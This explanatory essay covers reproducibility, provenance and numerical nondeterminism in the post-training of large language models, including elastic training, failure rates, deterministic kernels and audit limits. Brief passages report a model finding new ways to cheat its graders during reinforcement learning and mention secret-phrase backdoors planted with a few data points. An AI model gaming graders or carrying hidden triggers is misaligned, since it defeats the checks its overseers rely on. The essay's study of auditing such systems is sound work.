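# Reproducibility and provenance of post-trained models under elastic training

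## How a post-trained model is made and why training runs are interrupted

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in two phases. In pretraining, they fit the model to trillions of words of text. Post-training is everything they do between pretraining and release: fine-tuning on worked examples, training on preferences, reinforcement learning, and combining several trained versions into one. A model's provenance is the record of the data, code, settings, parent models and steps that went into making it. This record is harder to keep accurate when the machines change during a run. Large runs lose machines, gain machines and restart, often several times a day, and some now use elastic training, in which the run continues while the number of machines changes.

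### Weights, gradient steps and checkpoints

Weights also go by the name of parameters. Beam, an open-weight model that the company Reflection AI documents in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), has 501.3 billion of them. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the desired output and condenses the error into a single number, the loss. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a little way down its slope. In the simplest version,

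wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ

where wₜ stands for the weights after t steps, gₜ for the gradient at that point, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the move. Each gradient depends on the weights that all earlier steps left behind, so the steps form a chain and their order matters.

At each step, trainers average the gradient over a batch, a small portion of the data, because computing it over the whole dataset would take far too much computation. Batches can still be large. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives a maximum batch of 94.4 million tokens for pretraining the developer's larger model on 33 trillion tokens, which means at least about 350,000 steps.

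The optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into a move. Most optimizers use more than the current gradient. AdamW, a common one, keeps two running averages for every weight:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

and moves the weight by roughly η mₜ / √vₜ. DeepSeek set β₁ to 0.9 and β₂ to 0.95 for the parts of the model it trained this way. With β₁ at 0.9, a gradient from ten steps back still counts for about a third as much as the current one. Two runs with identical weights but different averages will therefore take different next steps.

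A checkpoint, the saved state of a run, may contain only the weights, which are enough to use the model. To resume training exactly, engineers also need the optimizer state, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's released weights take up 934 GiB (about 1 TB), while a full checkpoint from its pretraining took 7.7 TB and one from its reinforcement learning took 14.5 TB. Much of the extra space holds 32-bit copies of the weights and 32-bit optimizer state, at about 2 TB for each full set of numbers.

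### The stages of post-training

A pretrained base model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning trains the base checkpoint to predict good answers to a set of prompts, which produces a new checkpoint that responds in the expected format. People can write the answers, but other models often do. Reflection fine-tuned one branch of Beam on trajectories from an earlier version of the same model, after filtering them for correctness and quality. A trajectory is a model's complete attempt at a task, including its reasoning, actions and reward. So even at this stage, a model can be derived partly from another model that can't be identified by looking at the base checkpoint.

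Preference training starts from the fine-tuned checkpoint and uses a set of comparisons, each with two answers to one prompt and a mark for the better one. In the classic method, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people rank several responses, trainers fit a separate reward model to predict the rankings, and the main model is then trained to score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a reward model and instead adjusts the weights directly to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The comparisons need not involve any human judgment. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the preference data for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, included 125,000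 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one.

Reinforcement learning starts with a checkpoint, a pool of tasks and one or more graders. The model makes several attempts at each task, and generating an attempt is called a rollout. A grader, which may be a test suite, an answer checker or another model, scores every attempt. In the widely used family of methods called GRPO, the update makes an attempt's tokens more probable if it scored above the average for its group and less probable if it scored below. *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses that the method can only reinforce attempts that the model already makes. This is the main reason for fine-tuning first. Reflection drew on nearly a million tasks for Beam. A judge model rechecked the passing solutions to software and terminal tasks for cheating, and the engineers revised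 its instructions during the run as the model being trained found new ways to cheat. Because the model generates its training data during the run, no one can list the data beforehand.

Developers often train several specialist models and then need to combine them into one. Merging does this by arithmetic on the weights, with no further data. The simplest case, an equal-weight average of a fine-tuned checkpoint and the checkpoint it started from, appears in *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026). Merging takes little compute, but *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) notes that the results are often worse than those of other methods. Distillation takes more compute. It trains a student to match the token probabilities of one or more teacher models, often on text that the student itself generates. DeepSeek trained its specialists by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then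 distilled more than ten of them into a single student. Beam had two teachers, one for agentic work and one for conversation and safety, and every distillation step used 4,096 fresh attempts by the student. A student's provenance includes the history of each of its teachers.

The order of post-training stages varies between projects. Olmo 3 followed the standard sequence of fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model that was first distilled, then trained with DPO, and later trained with alternating rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with checkpoints averaged in between. Projects focused mainly on reasoning and agent work often skip preference training. The weights may also be converted to another numerical format after the last training step. Reflection offers Beam in three formats, and a user who downloads the smallest, which takes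 about 273.5 GiB, gets rounded versions of the final trained weights.

### How a run is spread over many machines

A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 GB of memory. The NVIDIA B200, a recent training processor (GPU), has 192 GB, and training needs several times more memory than the weights alone. Engineers therefore shard the model so that each GPU holds only a slice of the weights and of the optimizer state. To train faster, they also use data parallelism, running several copies of the sharded model, called replicas, each on its own part of the batch.

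In each training step, every replica computes a gradient on its share of the data. GPUs that hold the same slice of the weights in different replicas exchange their gradients and add them up. Each GPU then applies the sum to its slice, so all replicas again hold the same weights. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system with 10 to 20 replicas of thousands of GPUs each, where a step takes about 20 seconds.

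Every machine must take part in the exchange. If one disappears, the others wait for its data until a timeout ends the job, and operators usually restart everything from the last checkpoint. A slow machine also holds up the rest. On the 63-server cluster that Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses, operators repeatedly removed certain servers that had slowed down but not failed.

Reinforcement learning adds a second pool of machines to generate rollouts. For Beam, Reflection configured up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for rollouts, with further clusters where the model could run commands. The job had to restart if it lost a training machine, but losing a rollout machine required only a local repair.

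### Why machines leave a run

On a recurring Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about nine a day for the whole job, assuming eight GPUs per server. Hardware faults caused 78% of these interruptions, and GPU memory was the largest single cause at 22.9%. Another 5.5% came from numerical faults, including silent data corruption, in which a machine returns wrong numbers without reporting an error. In one such case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million.

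People usually cite an older figure from Llama 3 (2024) of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. Dividing each published count by the number of GPUs and the number of days makes the counts comparable.

| Run | GPUs | Period | Interruptions | Per 1,000 GPUs per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 pretraining | up to 16,384 | 54 days | 419 | 0.47 |
| Meta's recurring job | about 32,000 | – | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 0.29 |
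| Beam pretraining | 6,144 | 21.9 days | 103 | 0.77 |
| Beam reinforcement learning | about 10,500 | about 28 days | 99 | 0.34 |
| Lablup's cluster | 504 | 55 days | 17 | 0.61 |

The last column is accurate only to an order of magnitude, because one operator counted recoveries and another counted failures, and 17 events are too few for a precise rate. It suggests that a run on 10,000 GPUs would be interrupted three to eight times a day. Salpekar and colleagues give a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, or 0.8 in the units of the last column, which is well above what one would predict from their own smaller job.

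Training runs may also be interrupted because they use "spot" machines, which are spare capacity that cloud companies sell at a discount on condition that they can take it back. Engineers use the term "preemption" for taking machines away from a running job, which can happen with or without warning. A warning helps a great deal because it gives the job time to save its progress. AMD's *Fault tolerance and elastic training*, a guide to the company's training software, describes a setting that saves a final checkpoint and exits cleanly when the termination signal arrives.

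Companies also preempt jobs on their own clusters when other jobs matter more. Under DeepSeek's scheduler, "any running task may be preempted at any time". Reflection's scheduler ranks all jobs in a strict order and moves or stops lower-ranked jobs to make room for higher-ranked ones.

Finally, people stop runs on purpose. During the 21.9 days of Beam's pretraining, Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days, then relaunched the job with a collection of software fixes for the last fifth of its steps. DeepSeek rolled training back when the loss spiked. Tom's Hardware reported in *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* that 54 days of Llama 3 training included 47 planned interruptions as well as the unexpected ones. Engineers tend to change something during a deliberate stop, so these halts deserve more attention than their number suggests.

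A typical restart during Beam's pretraining took about an hour, including the slow return to full speed. Salpekar and colleagues found that a full restart at 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that leaves 44% of the time for training. Their elastic design raises the share to 80% by taking only the affected replica offline while the others keep training. Other designs swap in a spare machine, or shrink the job and enlarge it again later. Patil (2025), in *Train AI for less*, describes a Google Cloud version in which the user's own code can change the learning rate and batch size whenever the job changes size. In a small demonstration published by Google, its engineers killed one worker in a 48-chip run at around step 3,388, and the same process was training again from step 3,301 in under two minutes.

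Changing the number of machines in a training run usually requires resharding, which means redistributing the weights, optimizer state and data across the new set of machines. Reflection resized Beam's trainer across five configurations during one reinforcement learning campaign.

### An example run

The numerical examples below use an invented model. Its developer pretrained the base model, which has 100 billion parameters, on 16 trillion tokens. The released weights take up 200 GB at two bytes each. A full checkpoint, with 32-bit weights and AdamW's two averages, takes up about 1.2 TB.

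Fine-tuning uses 2 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096, with 512 sequences per step. Each step therefore covers 2,097,152 tokens, and the stage takes about 954 steps. Reinforcement learning runs for 10,000 steps of 8,192 trajectories, averaging 8,000 tokens each. That makes 81.9 million trajectories and about 655 billion tokens, over 300 times the fine-tuning data. The model and its tools produced nearly all of this text. Reflection counted more than 80 million rollouts in Beam's production jobs, so this scale is realistic. Machines join and leave throughout, for the reasons above.

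The developer then publishes the weights. Someone downloads the 200 GB file, perhaps a regulator, or an engineer who has traced a harmful answer to this model, and wants to know what produced the weights. The file holds 100 billion numbers but no documents, trajectories or log of the restarts.

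## Determinism, reproducibility and provenance are different things

The regulator with the 200 GB file may want to confirm that the developer trained on the data it declared. The engineer wants to know which data or reward led to the harmful answer. Someone else may want to repeat the training and get the same file. People call all three of these goals "reproducibility", but each requires different evidence, and a developer can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

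### Five properties

Let r be everything the developer chose, including the starting weights, data, code, settings and random seeds (the numbers that start the random-number generators). Let e be the environment, which consists of the chips, the software versions and the number of machines. Training produces weights w = F(r, e), although the result may vary between attempts with the same r and e. Let m(w) be a measurement of the model's behaviour, such as how often it gives a harmful answer.

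| Property | What has to be true | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Repeating F(r, e) with the same r and e always gives the same bits | Matching hashes from repeated runs, and code that fixes the order of every operation |
| Bitwise reproducibility | F(r, e) = F(r, e′) for any two environments in a stated range | Matching hashes from reruns on different hardware, preferably by different people |
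| Statistical reproducibility | m(w) for a rerun falls within the measured variation between runs | Enough reruns to measure the variation, and a test chosen beforehand |
| Provenance | A complete and accurate record exists of the r, e and steps that produced w | Records from the time of the run that nobody could alter later and that agree with independent sources |
| Causal attribution | m(w) would have differed if a particular piece of data or reward had differed | Reruns with that piece changed, or a prediction method that such reruns have confirmed |

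An NVIDIA software library for adding up long lists of numbers shows the difference between the first two rows. It has three settings. With the loosest, repeated sums can differ slightly. The "run-to-run" setting gives identical bits for the same input, configuration and GPU. The "GPU-to-GPU" setting does so even on different GPUs, but NVIDIA says it takes 20% to 30% longer for large sums. The "same configuration" condition is important for elastic training because a job that continues on fewer machines has changed e, so determinism guarantees nothing about the result. *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the manual for the PyTorch training library, warns that results may also differ between software releases and platforms.

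Statistical reproducibility is a weaker property than an exact match, but it takes more runs to establish. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) pins the versions of all 129 software packages and gives a hash of the dataset, but it does not claim bit-for-bit reproducibility, because some GPU operations are not deterministic. It instead looks for effects that are consistent across three models per configuration, each trained from a different seed. A fourth run from the same distribution would have a 50% chance of scoring outside the range of the first three. With n earlier runs the chance is 2/(n + 1), so getting it down to 5% takes 39 runs. That may be practical for a tiny model but not for one with 100 billion parameters.

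How one decides that two models behave alike also matters. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which is about using models rather than training them, notes that a model's most likely answer can look harmless while a sizeable share of its other possible answers are unsafe. Testers therefore need to compare rates over many sampled answers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) would require developers to specify a numerical tolerance and a statistical test where exact reruns are infeasible. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 Open Source AI Definition is looser, requiring developers to disclose enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system without specifying how to measure equivalence.

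Provenance concerns what happened in a particular run. Hatta lists what a training run's record must cover: code, data, settings, software, hardware and the random numbers the run drew. A seed alone does not determine those numbers, because they also depend on how the scheduler divided the work. Hashes tie a record to particular files but can't show that the run read them.

Causal attribution requires more than provenance. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a web standard for recording provenance, gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint while making the picture, but the picture doesn't derive from it. Similarly, a complete list of training data includes much that had no effect on any given answer. Identifying the data that did have an effect requires estimating how the model would have turned out without it, and random variation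 between runs makes this harder. Suppose the rate of harmful answers varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and removing a dataset lowers the rate by 1 point. A developer would need about 32 runs with the dataset and 32 without before the expected difference reached two standard errors.

For this reason, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines attribution in terms of all the models that a dataset might produce. *MAGIC* (2025) notes that the usual methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, not how the existing one would have behaved. Deterministic training removes the random variation and makes attribution possible for a single model, so it is useful to engineers even if nobody reruns the training on other hardware.

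### Hard cases

A model's training can stop being reproducible while its provenance survives. Suppose the developer of the example model kept a complete record of training, including every batch, all 81.9 million trajectories, each change in the number of machines and a hash of every checkpoint. Two years later, the developer has sold the GPUs, and a web service that the model called during training has closed. The record is still complete, but nobody can rerun the training, which was one way to check the record. The same thing happens with ordinary software. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *"Reproducible build" definition in OpenSSF glossary* (2025) noted that the files and environments needed for a rebuild may become unavailable or too expensive.

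A training run can also be reproducible when the stated provenance of its data is false. Suppose the developer publishes its fine-tuning file of 2 billion tokens and states that doctors wrote the answers, when another model wrote them. An auditor reruns all 954 steps and gets the same hash. The match confirms that the file produced the weights, but it is no evidence of who wrote the answers, which may be the main question for a medical product.

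Two models can also differ in most of their bits and behave identically in every test. For most users the difference wouldn't matter. But similar behaviour is poor evidence of a shared history, since one model might be a rerun and the other a distilled copy. Tests can also miss behaviours. If a behaviour never appears in 10,000 independent samples, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Testers could miss a behaviour triggered only by a secret phrase, however many ordinary prompts they try. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues note in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that a few data points can be enough to plant such a backdoor.

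Different training histories can produce the same weights. If an article appears on two websites, the weights come out the same whichever copy the developer used, even if the developer had a licence for only one. The same can happen in reinforcement learning. In the simplest form of GRPO, a group of attempts that all receive the same score contributes nothing to the update, because no attempt is above or below the average. Replacing that group with another of the same length whose attempts also all score the same would leave the update unchanged.

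Deliberate forgery is harder. An auditor with a log of weights wₜ and batches Bₜ can recompute each step and accept it if

‖wₜ₊₁ − g(wₜ, Bₜ)‖ ≤ ε

where g is the training step, the bars measure the distance between two sets of weights, and ε is an allowance for numerical noise. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed how a developer could exploit the allowance. The developer keeps the real weights but replaces a batch containing forbidden data. To find a substitute, it draws many random batches from the permitted data and picks the one whose step lands closest to the recorded weights. The developer has a motive if someone has demanded the deletion of their data, since honest retraining is expensive. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) describes forging in that situation as a "low-risk, high-reward, albeit unethical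 alternative".

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the noise in honest recomputation for several kinds of network, including the transformers behind language models. The errors from existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger. An auditor who sets ε at the level of honest noise would catch these forgeries, but the auditor has to know how large that noise is. For exact forgery, which has no error at all, Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a valid substitute batch is computationally infeasible even for some very simple models. Both papers deal with supervised training on a fixed dataset, not with reinforcement learning.

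As the duplicated article shows, a perfect rerun establishes only that a history could have produced the weights. Even without forgery, a different history may be the real one.

### The sceptical argument

One could conclude from all this that exact knowledge of a model's origin is a lost cause. The argument has three steps:

1. To know exactly what produced a model, one must be able to rerun its training bit for bit.
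2. Elastic post-training cannot be rerun bit for bit.
3. So the origin of such models cannot be known exactly.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Donaghy and colleagues argue for something close to premise 1, that without bitwise-reproducible operations, even a model with published data and code is not fully verifiable. If honest reruns always differ slightly from the original, an auditor has to tolerate small differences, and the effect of a few undisclosed training examples might fall within that tolerance.

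A trustworthy record made during a run can establish which data went in and in what order, even if the run can't be repeated. Much software security works like this. SLSA, an industry framework for protecting software from tampering while it is built and distributed, relies on a provenance record that the build platform itself generates, in a part of the system that the platform's operator controls. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* lists independent rebuilds as one optional way to meet its requirements.

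The sceptic can reply that an unchecked record is only as reliable as the person or system keeping it. Even people who recommend such records accept this. Courtès (2023), in *Attestation, reproducible builds, and bootstrapping*, quotes a message in which Brian Behlendorf pointed readers to SLSA while granting that "attestation is not proof". A record can also mislead when its keeper is honest. Agrawal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *From Pipelines to Provenance*, describe the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which attackers put a backdoor into the system that built the company's Orion software. SolarWinds then signed the infected update, which gave customers good reason to trust it, although the signature showed only who had released it.

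The reply is a good one, but it shows only that a record needs some independent check, which is not enough to support premise 1 as stated. A full bitwise rerun is one such check, and the examples of the doctors and the duplicated article show that it can still miss things that matter. A more defensible premise would be that nobody can know exactly what produced a model without either trusting the record-keeper or checking the record independently. The sceptic would then also have to show that every check other than a rerun fails.

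Premise 2 is a claim about engineering, and its "cannot" is ambiguous. It might mean that a bitwise rerun is impossible in principle, that it costs too much, or that developers don't usually keep the necessary records. Any one of these is enough for the argument if it holds for a given model, but only the first would make the problem permanent.

### The comparison with reproducible builds

A compiler turns source code into the binary file that computers run. An attack like the one on SolarWinds works because customers receive the binary and can't easily tell whether it matches the source. Reproducible builds address this. According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the result. The developer publishes all three, several parties compile the program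 separately, and they compare hashes. If an attacker has tampered with one party's build, its hash will differ from the others.

The method has limits even for software. SLSA warns that the rebuilders must be independent, because an attacker could compromise all of them through a flaw in build software they share. Rebuilding also doesn't protect against malicious source code, which every rebuilder would compile into the same malicious binary. A company with secret source code must either show it to several outsiders or pay for several separate build systems of its own.

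The first difficulty with training is that a mismatch means much less than it does for software builds. Reproducible Builds treats any deviation from the agreed result as suspect, which is reasonable when honest builds always match. But an honest rerun of ordinary training on a large cluster will usually give a different hash because of how computers round numbers. Hatta observes that outsiders might not get identical weights even if a developer released all 17 components in the top tier of the Model Openness Framework, a Linux Foundation scheme for grading openness.

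Cost is another obstacle. Volunteers can recompile a program on their own machines, but repeating a large model's training run takes a large cluster. Hatta concedes that it is unrealistic to expect most developers to make a trillion-parameter model fully reproducible at 2026 prices, and suggests starting with small models and letting third parties rebuild only parts of a run.

The deepest difference is in the inputs. A rebuild is useful because it lets people inspect source code, which they can read, instead of a binary, which they hardly can. Notes from a 2025 workshop, Reproducible Builds' *Collaborative Working Sessions*, propose "human verifiable inputs" as part of the definition. Training data hardly qualifies. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 3,700 years without a break to read the example model's 655 billion tokens of trajectories,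 and still wouldn't know what the model had learned. Those trajectories also didn't exist when the run began, whereas source code exists before anyone compiles it.

One part of the practice, using a hash to identify a release, carries over easily. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that the model behind a version name might change from one day to the next, and that users have no way to tell. Tang proposes that companies publish a hash for every version they deploy and make the model's answers repeatable, so that outsiders can reproduce them. This would establish which weights a company was using, but not how it had made them.

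## Why identical training steps give different numbers

Tang's proposal requires a company's model to give the same answer each time it gets the same input. Models usually can't do this by default, even with random token sampling turned off, mainly because of the same rounding that makes honest reruns of training differ.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point formats, which work like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. FP16, a 16-bit format, keeps 11 significant binary digits and reaches from −65,504 to 65,504. Near the ends of that range, neighbouring FP16 numbers are 32 apart, and the computer has to round anything in between. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with a = 65504, b = −65504 and c = 1:

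(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1

a + (b + c) = 65504 + (−65504) = 0

In the second line, b + c should be −65503, but the nearest number in FP16 is −65504, so the 1 disappears. Both lines follow the rules of the format, so neither answer is a malfunction. Floating-point addition is not associative, so the result depends on how the terms are grouped.

Longer sums leave more room for rounding to make the total depend on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the US AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which eight numbers whose exact sum is zero were added in 10,000 random orders, giving 102 different totals. A large model adds up thousands of products for every entry in a matrix multiplication. Many developers also train in BF16, which covers a wider range than FP16 but keeps only 8 significant binary digits.

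The hardware can change the answer too. Badash and colleagues multiply the lists (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) term by term in FP16 and add the products. The exact answer is 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 gives 0.0020 and its L40S gives 0. Badash and colleagues also report that the matrix units of these two chip generations have the same structure, so the example doesn't show which part of the computation causes the difference.

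### Where the differences enter a training step

A GPU runs a model as a series of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation. A kernel splits a long sum into pieces across the GPU's cores and then combines the partial sums, so the size of the pieces determines how the numbers are grouped. Software libraries contain many kernels for the same operation and select one based on the chip and the shape of the data. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that two kinds of GPU are not guaranteed to run the same kernel. Some frameworks also choose algorithms by autotuning, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) notes that their documentation lists this as a cause of nondeterminism.

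Reading the code doesn't show which kernels give identical results. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared two settings of a widely used attention kernel and found different bits in 31 of 32 token probabilities. For another operation, 18 settings gave identical results.

Atomic additions can make even a single kernel's result vary between runs. When many cores add to the same number in memory, an atomic addition ensures that no contribution gets lost, but the contributions are added in whatever order the cores finish. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the forward pass of a language model, which computes its output, normally contains no atomic additions. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, often uses them in attention. *DeepSeek-V4* explains how DeepSeek removed them from its training by having each of the GPU's processors add into its own buffer and then summing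 the buffers in a fixed order.

A kernel that is fast for 2,000 rows of data is slow for one, so libraries split the sums differently as the batch grows. The numbers for one text therefore depend on how many others the GPU is processing. In elastic training, they can change whenever machines leave and the remaining ones take over a larger share of the work.

Chips can also compute a × b + c in two ways. A fused multiply-add does it in one instruction and rounds once, whereas a separate multiplication and addition round twice. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, a and b are both 1.01, and c is −1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. The fused instruction gives 0.0001, but the separate steps round the product to 1.02 and give 0. Donaghy and colleagues found that compilers choose different methods on different hardware. They also found that hardware differs in how it handles subnormal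 numbers, which lie very close to zero (below about 0.00006 in FP16) and have fewer significant digits. Apple GPUs replace them with zero, while NVIDIA GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default.

Results can also differ when replicas exchange their gradients. With four replicas, the communication software may compute ((g₁ + g₂) + g₃) + g₄ or (g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄), depending on the message size. Losing a replica changes the grouping again. For part of its model, DeepSeek converts gradients to BF16 before sending them, which halves the traffic, and then adds them in a 32-bit format. The conversion rounds up or down at random, so reproducing it exactly also requires the same random numbers. Donaghy and colleagues note that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each produce a different sequence from the same seed. They solve this by computing each random number directly from the seed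 and the number's position in the sequence.

### Silent data corruption

All of these differences come from working hardware, whereas silent data corruption comes from faulty chips. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) explains that GPUs have strong protection against hardware errors, but faults in unprotected parts of their logic still get through.

The jump in 32 weights in Meta's run was obvious once someone looked at them, but smaller errors are harder to notice. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes how a wrong value can pass through the gradients into the weights while the loss looks normal. The error may cause a loss spike much later, or its only effect may be a somewhat worse model. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) studied intermittent faults in models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults looked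 like harmless rounding noise, and others caused brief spikes or lasting changes in the weights. Recomputing the latest step whenever an update looked suspicious worked well against the harmful faults.

Those models are small, and evidence from real faults is recent. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes itself as the first detailed public study of such faults in language-model training. It used machines flagged as unhealthy in a production fleet.

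Such a fault makes a run hard to repeat in a way that rounding does not. A rerun on healthy machines gives the correct numbers but not the developer's weights, and a log of data and settings does not record the fault. Determinism makes faults easier to detect, because if healthy machines always agree bit for bit, an engineer can run a step on two identical GPUs and treat any difference as a fault. Otherwise, a small fault is hard to tell from ordinary noise.

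### What deterministic mode removes

Deterministic mode consists of several settings. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) lists the ones its engineers needed for repeatable reinforcement learning. They turned on the deterministic modes of PyTorch and of the training software Megatron, restricted NVIDIA's matrix library, used a fixed pattern for sums across GPUs, and went back to an older attention kernel to get a deterministic backward pass. The table is for runs with all such settings on.

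| Cause of different numbers | Same machines and batches | Different chips or number of machines |
|---|---|---|
| Order of summation inside a kernel | Removed | Remains |
| Atomic additions | Removed | The replacement kernel may add in a different order |
| Kernels that depend on batch size | No effect | Remains |
| Fused multiply-add | No effect | Remains |
| Subnormal numbers | No effect | Remains if the chips treat them differently |
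| Sums across machines | Removed | Remains |
| Silent data corruption | Remains | Remains |

Addressing the last column requires doing arithmetic in the same order on all hardware, as the library that Donaghy and colleagues wrote for audits does. Such libraries exist, so rounding doesn't make a bitwise rerun impossible in principle. For the arithmetic, the sceptic's second premise therefore has to rest on cost or missing records.

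### Batch-invariant kernels

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The lab used temperature 0, the setting at which the software always picks the most probable next token, which would be expected to produce identical answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and the other eight gave it as New York City.

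The lab argued that inference (running a finished model) gives different numbers because the number of other requests reaching the server at the same moment varies. It said a popular explanation, that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, is wrong for inference because the forward pass gives the same bits whenever the whole batch is the same. To test this, the engineers wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For attention, this meant fixing the size of the pieces into which the kernel divides a sum, instead of the number of pieces. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is good evidence for the lab's explanation.

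The deterministic kernels were slower. An 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than with the standard software.

Other developers have adopted the idea. Within weeks, LMSYS had added it to SGLang, a program for serving models, with an average slowdown of 34%. Its engineers then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model twice with reinforcement learning and got identical curves. vLLM, another serving program, has a batch-invariant mode in beta. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists support for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, and vLLM-Ascend's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta version for Huawei's. DeepSeek uses batch-invariant, deterministic kernels in pretraining, post-training and inference, and reports minimal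 overhead.

Most operators of shared servers have less reason to use deterministic modes, which slow generation. Xin and colleagues found that those of vLLM and SGLang take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal, depending on the model and workload. *LLM-42* (2026) shows that a single request for determinism can cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%, and suggests that this may be why people mostly use the feature for debugging.

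Newer methods add much less overhead. Xin and colleagues keep many of the fast kernels and fix only the choices that depend on the batch, so each token takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal. They also used this method to replay rollouts from models of up to 70 billion parameters bit for bit, even when the other requests in the batch had changed. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch constant and adds 5.4% to 6.9% overhead in tests with batches of four.

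Their guarantee applies to one fixed set-up, including the type of GPU, the software version and the number of GPUs that share a copy of the model. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) removes the last condition with kernels that give the same bits whether one GPU or several hold the model. Its reinforcement learning test used only 256 maths problems and four GPUs.

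### How a last-bit difference grows

Consider two runs that start from the same weights and use the same data. Let δₜ be the difference between their weights after t steps, and εₜ the new rounding difference in the gradient at that step. For plain gradient steps and small differences,

δₜ₊₁ ≈ δₜ − η Hₜ δₜ − η εₜ

where η is the learning rate and Hₜ describes how the gradient changes when the weights change. Along a direction in which the loss surface has curvature h, each step multiplies the existing difference by 1 − ηh. The difference shrinks if ηh is between 0 and 2. It grows if the surface curves downwards or if ηh is above 2, and in a model with billions of weights, some directions usually do one or the other.

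Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how quickly the weights of identical training runs diverge in a model with 1 billion parameters. They started pretraining several times with the same initial weights, seed, code, settings and type of GPU. After one step, the distance between two runs was 2.5 millionths of the length of the weight vector. After 100 steps it was 1.9%, an average growth of about 9% per step. Running one copy on a different machine with the same type of GPU had almost no effect.

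The distance between the weights can't keep growing at that rate for long, because two unrelated sets of weights of equal length are only about √2, or 1.41, lengths apart. Two full runs with different seeds ended 1.42 lengths apart. When Chang and colleagues repeated a published run from its original seed on their own hardware and software, their final weights were 1.34 lengths from the published ones, only slightly closer than unrelated weights would be.

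Small differences matter most in pretraining because it starts from random weights. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small image classifiers with all other randomness removed and slightly altered one copy at a chosen point in training. At the very start, altering one weight was enough to make the two copies settle on different solutions, so that averaging their weights gave a worse model than either. The same change had far less effect 0.5% of the way through training. Models that had already been pretrained were orders of magnitude less sensitive to such changes, so fine-tuning should be less affected, although some language models became more sensitive with more pretraining. Even so, in short fine-tuning tests by Chang and colleagues, the losses of two runs with the same seed began to differ at step 3.

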